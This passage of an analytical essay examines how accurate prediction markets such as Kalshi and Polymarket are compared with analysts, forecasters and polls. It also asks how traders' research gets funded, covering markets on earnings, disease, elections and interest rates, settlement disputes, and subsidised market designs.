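Traders can also act on news that comes out after the consensus is fixed. Polymarket opened a contract on JPMorgan's earnings on 31 December 2025, with the consensus set at $4.94 a share. A week later the bank announced that it would take over the Apple Card and set aside $2.2 billion for losses on it. One trader sold, and told other users in the comments that the $4.94 predated the announcement. The price fell from about 95 cents to about 40, and JPMorgan reported $4.63. The trader made more than $3,500 using a public press release. Analysts could have read it too, but they could not change the $4.94 in the contract.

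Traders seem to react faster than analysts. When Tesla announced strong deliveries in October 2025, the price of its contract rose from 44 to 80 cents within an hour. Analysts raised their forecasts afterwards, but Tesla then missed. Over the whole sample, price changes tended to come before analysts' revisions in the same direction.

The two sources also contained different information. Surprises relative to analysts' forecasts explained 3.6% of the variation in share prices on announcement day, and the two kinds of surprise together explained 5.8%.

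Since those first two months, researchers have started to ask why the market does better. LeCompte (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Better than Humans as Earnings Analysts?*, describes a paper on the subject by Daniel Rabetti, Jiaqi Shao and Che Zhang, who use 469 contracts up to February 2026 and assume in their title that the market is superior. One possible explanation is that analysts' forecasts are slanted, and another is that a minority of traders are skilled. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, reports that about 3% of Polymarket accounts are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. Chloe Feng, whose study of 338 earnings contracts appears in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026), likewise credits a small group who bet against the majority.

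Inside information is a less flattering possible explanation for the markets' accuracy. Benzinga reports that researchers at London Business School and Yale found earnings markets to be more accurate for clients of one accounting firm, which they did not name. If people at that firm were trading, the markets' advantage over analysts would come from information the analysts could not properly obtain.

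### Flu and measles

In the FluSight project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), research groups submit weekly forecasts of flu hospitalisations, which the project combines into a single forecast. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compares these forecasts with Polymarket's odds on the same totals in 16 weekly markets between January and May 2026.

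The market did better than only about 17% of the individual models, though a chart in the paper gives 14% on one scoring rule and 23% on another. The combined FluSight forecast beat the market on all three scoring rules.

A less accurate forecast can still improve a better one if it contains different information, so Dudley and Magdaleno looked for the best mixture of market odds and the combined forecast. The best weight for the market was zero on both the Brier score and the log score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. On a third score, which gives credit for near misses, the best weight was 18%, but this improved the score only from 1.885 to 1.873. They chose these weights after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the market's usefulness, so the two zeros are strong evidence that it added nothing.

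No such project exists for measles, so the market was compared with a standard statistical model that forecasts case counts only from their past pattern. The model beat the market in every month from January to April 2026, with log scores about 34% better. Traders had the same case counts and could have fitted the model in minutes.

The prices also contained errors. The flu contracts were on cumulative hospitalisations, which cannot fall, but prices in the first market implied a nearly 8% chance of a total below the one already reported. Anyone could have made money by selling those contracts. That probability dropped to about 1% within a few weeks but never reached zero. Only $15,000 to $25,000 changed hands in an average week, so traders had little to gain by correcting the prices.

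The sample is only sixteen markets, from one flu season and four months of measles, all on one exchange. Dudley and Magdaleno argue that their method favoured the market because they averaged its score over its whole life, including late prices that reflected newer data. But the average also included early prices, which may have had the opposite effect. The measles result is harder to explain away, because the market lost to a model that used only past counts, which suggests that few capable people were trading.

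### Elections

Prediction markets earned their reputation in elections, and their most famous success is the 2024 US presidential race. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares market prices with the forecasts of poll-based models, which turn polls and other data into probabilities. Kalshi supplied its trading data for the research. The table gives average daily Brier scores for the last month of the campaign, or the last six days for House districts.

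| Contests | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National presidential race (1) | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Battleground states (7) | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| All state and district presidential contests (56) | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| Senate races (19) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| House districts (24) | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | no forecast |

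The gap in the national race comes from one event, so it is less decisive than it looks. Kalshi gave Donald Trump about a 57% chance of winning on average, and the models gave him about 50%. Trump won, so Kalshi's squared error was about 0.185 and the models' was about 0.25. If Kamala Harris had won, which had a 43% chance on Kalshi's own odds, Kalshi's squared error would have been about 0.325 and the models' would still have been about 0.25.

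The seven battleground states add much less evidence than seven independent tests would, because Trump won them all and the polls had the same error in each. Polymarket's better score is also weak evidence of better forecasting. One trader bet more than $30 million on Trump on Polymarket, where the price averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. If that bet helped raise the price, it also improved Polymarket's score, because Trump won.

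Crane and Strumpf also tested which forecasts would have made money. Betting on the models' forecasts against Kalshi's prices on the national race every day would have lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar. This loss reflects the same single result, since following the models meant buying Harris contracts all month. In the Senate races, where outcomes differed, following FiveThirtyEight would have earned 5 cents on the dollar and following The Economist would have lost 7. In the House districts, following FiveThirtyEight would have earned 58 cents, but those contracts were new and drew only $236,000 in total.

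The paper responds more convincingly to critics who said in 2024 that the market favoured Trump because its traders were mostly young men who liked him. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. But most of the money came from places that voted heavily for Harris, and people who traded only once mostly bet on her. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their bets were unrelated to the politics of where they lived.

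Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* gives a much less favourable view of how markets performed in the same election. It compares the odds with the results in more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), 93% of markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt is a smaller exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract.

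The exchanges listed different questions, though. Polymarket in particular had many on exact winning margins or on whether a candidate would say a certain word, and prices on these were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate, but PredictIt was still more accurate than either.

On identical contests, however, Crane and Strumpf found that PredictIt did worse than both larger exchanges in the national race and slightly worse than Kalshi in the two battleground states it covered. Rankings of forecasters can therefore depend heavily on which questions they include.

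Jack Such, a spokesman for Kalshi, objected in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the right test was calibration, on which Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate". He is right that a market shouldn't be scored lower for taking on uncertain questions. But calibration is an easy test to pass. A forecaster who says 30% every morning passes if the event happens on 30% of days. Neither measure bears directly on the second premise, because Clinton and Huang did not score any experts on the same questions.

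Clinton told DL News that the researchers were more concerned with differences between exchanges than with accuracy. Exchanges priced the same event differently, and their daily price movements were largely unrelated. On 62 of the last 65 days before the election, the prices of the Harris and Trump contracts did not add up to a dollar. If traders had all been responding to the same political news, prices on the exchanges should have moved together. So some of the daily movement that news channels report as a change in a candidate's chances is probably noise.

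The 2026 midterm elections were a second large test. Reuters summarized the overall result in its headline, *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reported that markets largely did better than late polls at predicting the winners of several key races. But it is fairer to compare markets with models that turn polls into forecasts, because a poll only measures opinion when it is taken.

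Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times comparison of prediction markets and forecasts. The markets were no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign, but they beat the forecasts near Election Day, when the polls and the forecasts based on them were out of date.

This is roughly what one would expect if traders begin with the polls and then add newer information. Gouker told CJR that polls are among the main inputs to prediction markets, which he thinks would become much less efficient without them. If he is right, the markets' efficiency depends partly on someone paying for polls.

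### Central banks and superforecasters

These comparisons mostly set markets against analysts and statistical models. Teams of people chosen because they forecast well are harder to beat. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's later research, employs such people, called "superforecasters", who need no special expertise in the subject.

Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters' forecasts with Polymarket's odds on whether four central banks would raise, hold or cut interest rates. Across 25 meetings, the two sides had 1,756 daily forecasts in common. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159, and were ahead on 76% of days. Averaging within each meeting first, so that meetings with more days of forecasts don't count for more, gives scores of 0.102 and 0.126, the same gap.

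Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result. The 1,756 forecasts cover only 25 outcomes, and central banks often make similar decisions around the same time. But Karvetski included every day on which both sides had a forecast, which left little room to pick favorable cases.

The columnist Aaron Brown, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives, used the data to test a betting strategy. Buying whenever the superforecasters' probability was above Polymarket's price, and selling whenever it was below, would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar bets, a return of 7.5%.

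Brown then looked for the best mixture of the two forecasts. It gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters and 40% to Polymarket, and it was more accurate than either alone. That improvement is weak evidence, because Brown seems to have fitted the weights to past meetings, and a mixture fitted this way can never score worse than the better of the two forecasts on the same data. The 40% weight is more informative, since the same kind of exercise gave Polymarket's flu odds no weight on two scores out of three.

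Market prices and expert forecasts were both too cautious. Events to which they gave less than a 20% chance almost never happened, and events above 80% almost always did. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how its forecasters could gain from this. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market odds stayed in the low 90s. The cut came, but the extra confidence improved their Brier score by only about 0.01 a day. Small gains like this can add up to a steady lead, but a forecaster who says 100% too often will eventually be wrong and take a large penalty.

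Interest-rate decisions are unusually orderly, because central banks meet on fixed dates and signal their intentions in advance. Karvetski's result may not carry over to wars or coups, where the useful information is often secret and a trader who has it can profit from it.

### Why markets win some comparisons and lose others

Markets did best against single forecasts and worst against good combinations of forecasts. On temperatures, they beat the best product by 10% but a weighted combination by only 3 or 4%. Market prices were about as accurate as economists' consensus forecasts, and less accurate than a panel of superforecasters and FluSight's combined model. This makes sense if a market mainly pools what different people know. It should beat most individuals in the pool, but it is less useful to someone who already has a good average of forecasts.

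Most individual flu models beat Polymarket, and so did a simple measles model that any trader could have run. Traders stood to make little money from these forecasts, and the market price did not reflect them. Publishing expert forecasts is therefore not enough for a market to match them, because someone must also find them worth trading on.

Markets also improve most on expert forecasts that have large or predictable errors. From November to June, when the National Blend's error was large, Kalshi's traders beat it by 10 to 16%. From July to October, when it was usually within about two degrees, they beat it by 1 to 4%. In Miami, where the weather changes least from day to day, they had no reliable lead. For company earnings, traders could improve on analysts' forecasts because these were predictably too low and traders had no incentive to please company managers.

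The other advantage of market prices is that they update continuously. This helped in the last days of the midterm campaign and in the JPMorgan contract, but it matters less to someone who needs a forecast months ahead, when traders have little fresh news to react to.

The second premise therefore holds for only some buyers. A shipping firm that relies on one forecaster's hunch about the strike would probably do better using the price in a busy market. If it already pays for a panel of good forecasters, it would do better to keep the panel and treat the market price as one more forecast.

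## Who pays for the analysis behind a market price

A shipping firm pays nothing for the market price it adds to its panel of forecasters, but experts did much of the work that made the price accurate, since traders read their forecasts before betting. The third premise, that prices would stay accurate without those experts, therefore depends on whether traders can win enough money to pay for the research themselves.

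### The budget for one question

The two sides of each contract put up the dollar that the winner collects, so trading moves money between traders but does not create any. Informed traders can therefore earn only what uninformed traders lose, plus anything a sponsor adds, minus the exchange's fees.

Suppose traders stake $20,000 in total, counting both sides, on whether the dockworkers will strike before October, and the uninformed ones lose 5% of that total. This leaves $1,000, before fees, to pay for all the research that anyone does on the question. According to River Markets' *Kalshi fees*, a trader who accepts someone else's offer on a 50-cent contract pays 1.75 cents, and the trader who made the offer pays 0.44 cents. On 20,000 such contracts, informed traders would pay $350 if they always accepted offers and about $88 if they always made them, leaving them between $650 and $912.

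A newsletter with 5,000 subscribers paying $5 a month takes in $25,000 a month. If it covers 25 questions a month, it has $1,000 for each, the same as the market. But the newsletter's writer gets all of that money and can plan on it, whereas several traders compete for the market's $1,000 and may each pay to find out the same thing. The writer can also sell one finding to all 5,000 subscribers, while a trader can profit from it only until the price reflects it.

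Many markets are smaller than this one. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied Kalshi contracts up to April 2025, excluding those with less than $1,000 of trading. The median contract had $8,982 staked on it, and 5% of that would pay for $449 of research. The average in the busiest tenth was $526,245, and 5% of that would match the newsletter's monthly income. A few famous questions attract far more money. By mid-November 2025, bettors had put $44 million into a Polymarket contract on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). Five per cent of that is $2.2 million, or more than seven years of the newsletter's revenue.

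The 5% is an assumption and could be too high. *Who Aggregates Information* (2026) tracked about 24 hours of trading in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, in which ordinary accounts lost $66,700 on $10.38 million traded. That is 0.64%, which would leave $128 for research on the port strike. There is so little to find out about five-minute Bitcoin bets, though, that they may be a poor guide to other questions.

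*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses 41.6 million trades on Kalshi to measure the profits of market makers, the traders who post offers for others to accept. Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on markets about a single company or person and 0.82 cents on markets about topics such as inflation or share indices. On 20,000 contracts, that comes to $382 and $164. Uninformed traders must lose more in total than makers earn, because their losses also cover what makers lose to informed traders.

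Much of this money does not pay for research on the question. Bartlett and O'Hara found that buyers of "yes" on single-name markets overpaid at every price level. A maker could sell to them, hold the position until the market settled, and win on 63.4% of contracts without knowing anything about the company or person.

Some of the money that uninformed traders lose goes to people who happen to have inside information. In February 2026, Kalshi traders exchanged 888,006 contracts on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. A relative had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet on what they had heard. The "yes" price fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend. The price became more accurate, but nobody had done any analysis. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a worse use of the money, in which traders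 move the price of an underlying asset to win a contract that depends on it. In that paper's model, uninformed traders' losses fund manipulation that makes the underlying market less informative.

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. This concentration could help research, since someone who trades on hundreds of questions can spread the cost of a good model over all of them. But large share-trading firms such as Citadel Securities stayed away from Kalshi during the period Bartlett and O'Hara studied, partly because they had no way to hedge their positions. Susquehanna, the best-known professional firm to join, already had experience in sports betting.

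### Why a price can't reveal everything

Even a large budget would not produce a perfect price. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot reflect all information if gathering it costs money.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the return on a risky asset has two parts. Traders can pay to learn the first, and nobody can learn the second. Those who pay are called informed. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to returns, so they can guess from a high price that the informed traders have good news. They can't be sure, because the price also moves for reasons unrelated to news. The model represents these reasons as random changes in the supply of the asset, called noise. In a prediction market, a wave of fans betting on their own candidate would have a similar effect.

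Without noise, the market breaks down because traders can't settle on either doing research or skipping it. If informed traders learn that a strike is likely, they buy until the price matches what they know, and everyone else can learn the same thing from the price. Each informed trader then realises that he could have skipped the research and looked at the price. But once they all stop paying for research, the price no longer reflects any, and anyone who does a little can profit from it.

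With noise, the price reveals only part of what informed traders know, and they can profit from the rest. More people do research until the gain from being informed only covers the cost. Each newcomer reduces the reward by making the price more revealing and taking a share of the winnings. For example, if researching the port dispute costs $400, two researchers could split the $1,000 and come out $100 ahead each. A third would cut everyone's share to $333, which is less than the research costs, so he stays out. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium" because the price has to be wrong often enough for informed traders to recover the cost of their research.

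The model also gives a formula for how much the price misses. As a share of the variation that traders could learn about, it is

(e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

where *c* is the cost of research, *a* is how strongly traders dislike risk, and *n* is the ratio of learnable to unlearnable variation. If half the variation is learnable, *n* is 1. If *a* times *c* is 0.05, the price then misses about 11% of what research could have found. Doubling the cost of research raises this to 22%. At about seven times the original cost, nobody does any research and the price misses everything.

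This matters for the third premise because published analysis lowers the cost of research. A trader who can read a free report on the dockworkers' pension fund spends less than one who has to get the accounts and work through them. If analysts lose their readers and stop publishing, the model predicts prices will become less accurate. The decline is gradual at first because some traders will pay for the research themselves.

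Surprisingly, the amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More uninformed trading makes research more profitable, which attracts more informed traders, and in the model their effect on price accuracy exactly offsets that of the added noise. But Hanson told the Cato Institute that prices become more accurate as more "sheep", who trade for reasons other than information, attract more "wolves", who trade because they know something. The two accounts differ because informed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model can buy only one piece of information, at a fixed cost, so additional informed traders all learn the same thing. In reality, a bigger prize could pay for a more thorough investigation, and some investigations have a minimum cost. If nobody can learn anything useful about the pension fund for less than $2,000, a market with $1,000 to offer gets no research on it.

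The evidence is mixed on whether busier markets have more accurate prices. On Kalshi, cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply. Bürgi and colleagues found that this bias was worst in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but that among the rest it did not shrink as trading grew. According to *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, uninformed traders can push prices away from the truth, but without them informed traders may earn too little to bother.

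Grossman and Stiglitz wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it", and they showed that prices reveal most of what can be known when information is cheap to acquire. Traders have some information without doing any research for the market. A crane operator who hears how his colleagues plan to vote can bet on it, and people who follow politics as a hobby would read the polls anyway. Hayek's argument about scattered local knowledge applies best to information like this, and much less to a question that somebody has to spend two weeks studying.

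### When nobody will take the other side

A market also needs people willing to trade with someone better informed. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, described a market in which everyone is rational, started with the same beliefs, has no reason to trade except information, and knows all this about everyone else. If a trader in such a market offers 35 cents for a strike contract, her only possible reason is that she knows something that makes it worth more, so nobody sells to her. If somebody did agree to sell, she would have to wonder what he knew. So nobody trades, however much private information people have, and research earns nothing.

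A 2024 article in Works in Progress used this result to explain why prediction markets were small. Savers avoid them because every dollar won is a dollar lost by someone else, and fees make the average return negative. Gamblers like bets that are exciting and over quickly. In March 2024 people had bet only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon, compared with £227,421 on a minor tennis match in progress. Without savers or gamblers, skilled traders have only each other to trade with.

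The same article calls the theorem an unrealistic extreme. Sophisticated firms constantly trade currencies and options with one another, often because one side wants protection against a risk. People also overrate their own judgement, which is enough to start a trade. The article wrongly predicted that prediction markets would not grow dramatically even if every legal obstacle were removed.

Its explanation has held up better than its forecast, because much of the growth came from gamblers. Early in 2026, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Some serious questions attract gamblers too. CJR reports that by the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, people had bet half a billion dollars on Polymarket on when the strikes would come. The money available for research therefore depends on how exciting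 a question is to bet on, so there is more for a war than for a pension dispute.

### When readers act on the price

Research can also become unprofitable because people act on the forecast. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considered a central bank that adjusts interest rates to keep private forecasts of inflation at its target, say 2%. Suppose oil prices rise, and inflation will reach 3% unless the bank raises rates. If traders forecast 3%, the bank raises rates and keeps inflation at 2%, so the forecast is wrong. If traders anticipate this and forecast 2%, the bank leaves rates alone and inflation reaches 3%, so that forecast is wrong too.

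When the bank follows such a rule strictly, the model usually has no consistent outcome. A looser rule can allow many consistent outcomes, so that inflation depends partly on which one people happen to expect. Bernanke and Woodford accepted that private forecasts may contain useful information, but they concluded that a central bank still needs its own explicit model of the economy. In practice that means employing economists. The port minister would be in the same position if she made it a rule to mediate whenever the strike contract went above 30 cents.

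The economist Scott Sumner proposed a market in contracts on total national spending, in which the central bank would subsidize traders. The bank would offer to buy and sell the contracts at a fixed price equal to its target, and the trades would set policy. Traders who expected too much spending would buy, and each purchase would automatically tighten the money supply. Because the price would be fixed, the bank would judge what traders expected by the number of purchases. Traders who were right would make money, some of it from the central bank. The scheme would need enough informed traders to set policy for a whole economy, which nobody has tested.

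The problem does not arise when readers can't affect the outcome. For example, farmers can act on the odds of rain without changing the weather.

A shared number can also do harm if people rely on it too heavily. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) modelled people who want to be right but also want to match everyone else, such as commentators who would rather be wrong with others than alone. Each person has a private estimate, and everyone sees one public number. The public number helps people estimate the truth and predict what others will say, so they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it pushes all their answers in the same direction.

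For example, suppose private estimates have an average squared error of 1, and people care three times as much about matching others as about being right. Someone then publishes an estimate with an average squared error of 8. People would be most accurate if they gave it one-ninth of the weight, but in the model they give it a third. Their average squared error rises from 1 to 1.33, so they would have been better off without it.

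Svensson (2006) replied that this can happen only when the public number is much less accurate than what people already know. In Morris and Shin's own model, publishing a number that is at least as accurate as a typical private estimate always helps. If the public number in the example had a squared error of 1 instead of 8, it would reduce people's average squared error to 0.68. The price in a busy market is usually accurate enough to help, since prices generally did at least as well as individual forecasters. Polymarket's flu odds did not, and a television channel that reported them could have made epidemiologists' estimates worse.

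The risk to the third premise is more indirect. If forecasters move their published numbers towards the market price to avoid standing out, traders learn less from them, and the price depends more on its own earlier level.

### Who pays for polls

Traders get much of their information from sources that other people pay for. Taxpayers fund the official statistics used to settle inflation contracts and the National Weather Service, whose forecasts Kalshi's temperature traders improve on. Newspapers employ reporters, universities and broadcasters commission polls, and analysts supply the benchmark for earnings markets. None of these sources gets a share of traders' profits.

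Polls are the clearest test of what would happen if one of these inputs disappeared. People bet heavily on US presidential elections long before scientific polling began in the 1930s, and the record of those markets gives some reason to doubt Gouker's view that election markets would become much less efficient without polls. *Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2004) covers the 15 elections from 1884 to 1940. The mid-October favourite won eleven of them and lost one, in 1916, and the odds in the other three were about even. Crane and Strumpf add that bettors priced the 1900 election accurately although they were mostly urban, male and financially active.

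Those bettors had other information, including newspapers' straw polls and the parties' own canvassing. Many of the elections were also one-sided, so picking the winner was easier than judging the odds in a close race today. But the record suggests that bettors could still set odds on a presidential election without public polls, probably with larger errors.

Traders could also commission their own polls. The French trader who bet more than $30 million on Trump in 2024 told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had paid for surveys asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote. In this case trading profits paid for research, as the advocates predict, but he kept the results private until after the election. Before then, the public saw only their effect on the price.

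It worked because the market was very large. If a decent poll costs $30,000 and uninformed traders lose 5% of the money staked, a market needs $600,000 of trading to pay for one poll. The 24 House districts on which Kalshi offered contracts in 2024 drew $236,000 in total, an average of just under $10,000 each. That would leave about $490 to research each district, which is too little for a poll. Those were the contests in which FiveThirtyEight's model beat the market, even with public polls available. If public polling stopped, odds on the presidency would probably remain useful, but odds on smaller races would lose their main source of information, and those markets would be too small to fund a replacement.

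### The Myrnohrad map

Markets also need experts after the event to establish what happened. Kalshi's staff decide whether the facts meet a contract's resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether it pays out. Polymarket refers disputed cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, and voters on the losing side forfeit money to the winners. Both exchanges' criteria often refer to an outside source that may have no connection to the exchange.

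In November 2025, people on Polymarket were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* reproduces the rules of one contract, which would pay "yes" if the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, shaded any part of a particular road junction red on its map by the end of 15 November. Temporary glitches and errors in the map were not supposed to count.

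Almost nobody expected Russia to take the junction in time, and "yes" contracts were so cheap that buyers could make up to 33,000%. Shortly before the market settled, someone edited the Institute for the Study of War's map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. The contract paid out on "yes", and the advance was gone from the map by the next morning. The Institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved", dated it to the night of 15–16 November and apologised, but did not mention betting.

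Reports disagree on some details. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the change on the morning of 15 November, many hours before the night when the Institute said it happened. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* says users had bet $1.3 million on the town, while Struct shows $289,000 for the 15 November contract alone. On 18 November the Institute removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the Institute had fired him, but the Institute did not confirm this. None of these accounts shows that whoever changed the map had placed a bet.

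The Institute had not agreed to settle the bets and told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to people using its maps this way. It makes the maps for the public, officials and the press. Polymarket's bettors got free use of the maps to settle their bets, while the Institute had to deal with the damage to its reputation and add notices to its map showing when edits were in progress.

Journalists can end up in the same position. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian 2026) describes how people who had bet on "no" demanded that Fabian change his report, first by email and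 then with death threats. One offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him to change it. Fabian refused and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts and said that prediction markets "depend on the integrity of independent reporting".

Cases like these are rare. Astral Codex Ten points out that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so a few are bound to go wrong. Many contracts, such as those on sports results, also rely on sources that are much harder to tamper with. But a market on a distant battle needs someone to find out who controls a road junction, and the bets can be worth far more than that person's salary. Exchanges could use their fees to pay for independent settlement, making some of the experts they rely on suppliers, but this would not protect a reporter whose story happened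 to decide a bet.

### Paying for an answer

Hanson proposes to address the shortage of research money by having people who want a question answered subsidise a market on it, as the foundation does in his neutrino story. Traders would then turn their attention to that question.

In 2003 Robin Hanson published a design for a subsidized market, called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A sponsor funds an automated trader that always quotes a price. Anyone can move the price by trading with it, and if the event happens they receive *b* × ln(new price ÷ old price), where *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. If the event doesn't happen, the same formula applies to the "no" prices. If the result is negative, they lose that amount.

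Suppose the port contract starts at 50 cents and *b* is 1,443, which limits the sponsor's loss to $1,000. A trader who finds out for certain that the strike will happen can push the price almost to a dollar and collect nearly all of the $1,000. A trader whose research shows a 70% chance moves the price to 70 cents. She gains $485 if there is a strike and loses $737 if there isn't, so she expects to make $119. The sponsor pays according to how much traders improve the forecast, but a partial improvement earns little. For the same research to earn her an expected $1,000, the sponsor would have to put about $8,400 at risk.

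Works in Progress gives three reasons why hardly anyone subsidizes prediction markets. First, prices are public, or leak easily when they are not, so each person who wants the answer would rather someone else paid. Second, a subsidy costs more because it has to attract a crowd of traders, while a client who hires forecasters pays only one team. Third, clients already have analysts and consultants, who also explain their reasoning and estimate what would happen under different choices. Extra accuracy may not be worth much either, since people often do the same thing whether the probability is 60% or 63%.

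At a 35% chance of a strike, the shipping firm spends $200,000 to send its ships elsewhere. If it knew for certain whether the strike would happen, it would divert them only 35% of the time and save $130,000 on average. That is far more than the subsidy in the example, so the firm could afford to sponsor a market even if its rivals read the price for free. But it could spend the same money on a consultant with contacts in the union, ask questions about the findings and keep them to itself.

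Kalshi subsidises selected markets by paying traders who post offers in them. Bartlett and O'Hara describe the payments as a small fixed daily pool, and traders earn them for making it easier to trade, whether or not they have done any research. Governments could subsidise markets without worrying about free riders, since a public forecast can benefit everyone. The US government nearly did this with the Policy Analysis Market, which would have covered events in the Middle East, but it cancelled the project in 2003 after a public outcry. Hanson recalls that one of the main complaints was that the government already paid intelligence professionals to answer such questions.

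He thinks take-up has been slow because incumbents don't want a rival authority and because most of the benefit of an innovation goes to people other than those who introduce it. Free riding can't be the whole explanation, because most of the companies he approached declined even internal markets, whose forecasts they could have kept to themselves. Managers may have had the political reasons he suggested, but they may also have thought that their own analysts told them enough.

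## Questions that markets do not answer

Companies could subsidise markets on the questions that matter to them, but hardly any do, so busy markets mostly form around questions people enjoy betting on. The argument's fourth premise is that these are also the questions people care about. A market may fail to produce a useful price for a question because too few people want to bet on it, the answer is years away, nobody can write a clear rule for settling it, or the question is about what a decision would cause.

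### What people bet on

The magazine Asterisk (2026) published an audit of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its author removed categories that seemed never to be useful, including sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and bets on which words a public figure will say. That left 13,500 markets. The author then used software from FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasters, to sort them by what a reader might use them for, and adjusted the criteria until the sorting looked right. This process classed 6,797 markets as potentially useful, about 3.5% of the original total.

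The author runs FutureSearch, whose forecasts compete with market prices, so has something to gain by showing that markets neglect useful questions. But they also set up Google's current internal prediction market and write as a disappointed optimist.

| Use | Example | Markets | Volume | Where the money went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring risks | Will Pakistan strike India by Friday? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitics more than anything else |
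| Interpreting news | How much does closing the Strait of Hormuz raise the chance of a US recession? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% on US interest rates |
| Planning around policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $288 million on a government shutdown |
| Checking leaders' claims | Will Trump carry out a threat to strike Iran? | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds on the Epstein files |
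| Producing new information | Which company will have the best AI model? | Dozens on AI | $25 million on AI | Short-term rankings based on users' votes |

Markets did best at monitoring risks. The median risk-monitoring market had $82,000 of trading. Of these markets, 199 covered conflicts and settled daily or weekly, so an energy trader or a shipping company could follow a war almost as it escalated. But the author had not seen a news organisation break a story because of a market price. Few people bet on a story until it is big, so somebody else still has to notice the danger first. Quieter risks, such as disease and climate, attracted few traders.

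Markets on leaders' claims had one notable success in June 2025, when many Middle East experts dismissed the idea that Trump would strike Iran's nuclear sites. Market prices implied a 58% chance of a strike that week, and it later emerged that American bombers were already on their way. The author also thought 196 markets on tariffs, with $144 million of trading, gave businesses new and accurate information. Much of the money bet on economic news was on interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast.

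These useful markets are a small part of the business. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi went on sport, and more than 80% on Polymarket went on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Useful markets drew about $466 million a month in early 2026, roughly 2% of the $20 billion monthly total that Futrelle cites. This was down from $534 million a month around the presidential election of November 2024, and the median useful market has since shrunk from $81,000 to $42,000. Total trading multiplied during 2025, but the extra gamblers did not move on to useful markets.

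The 2% figure depends on the author's judgement of what is useful. The audit left out markets on weather and company earnings, although their prices contain useful information. Including them would raise the share, but sport would still dominate.

The audit also tested whether more trading makes prices more accurate. The author compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes, using the Brier score and a measure of calibration. Busier markets were more accurate among those lasting 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, but the author found no statistically significant link among shorter ones. This may be because the busiest short markets are on the most entertaining topics and attract less informed traders. Busy markets may also cover harder questions, which would hide some of the benefit of extra trading. Useful markets became more accurate until early 2025,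 then stopped improving.

### Why the boom did not reach most questions

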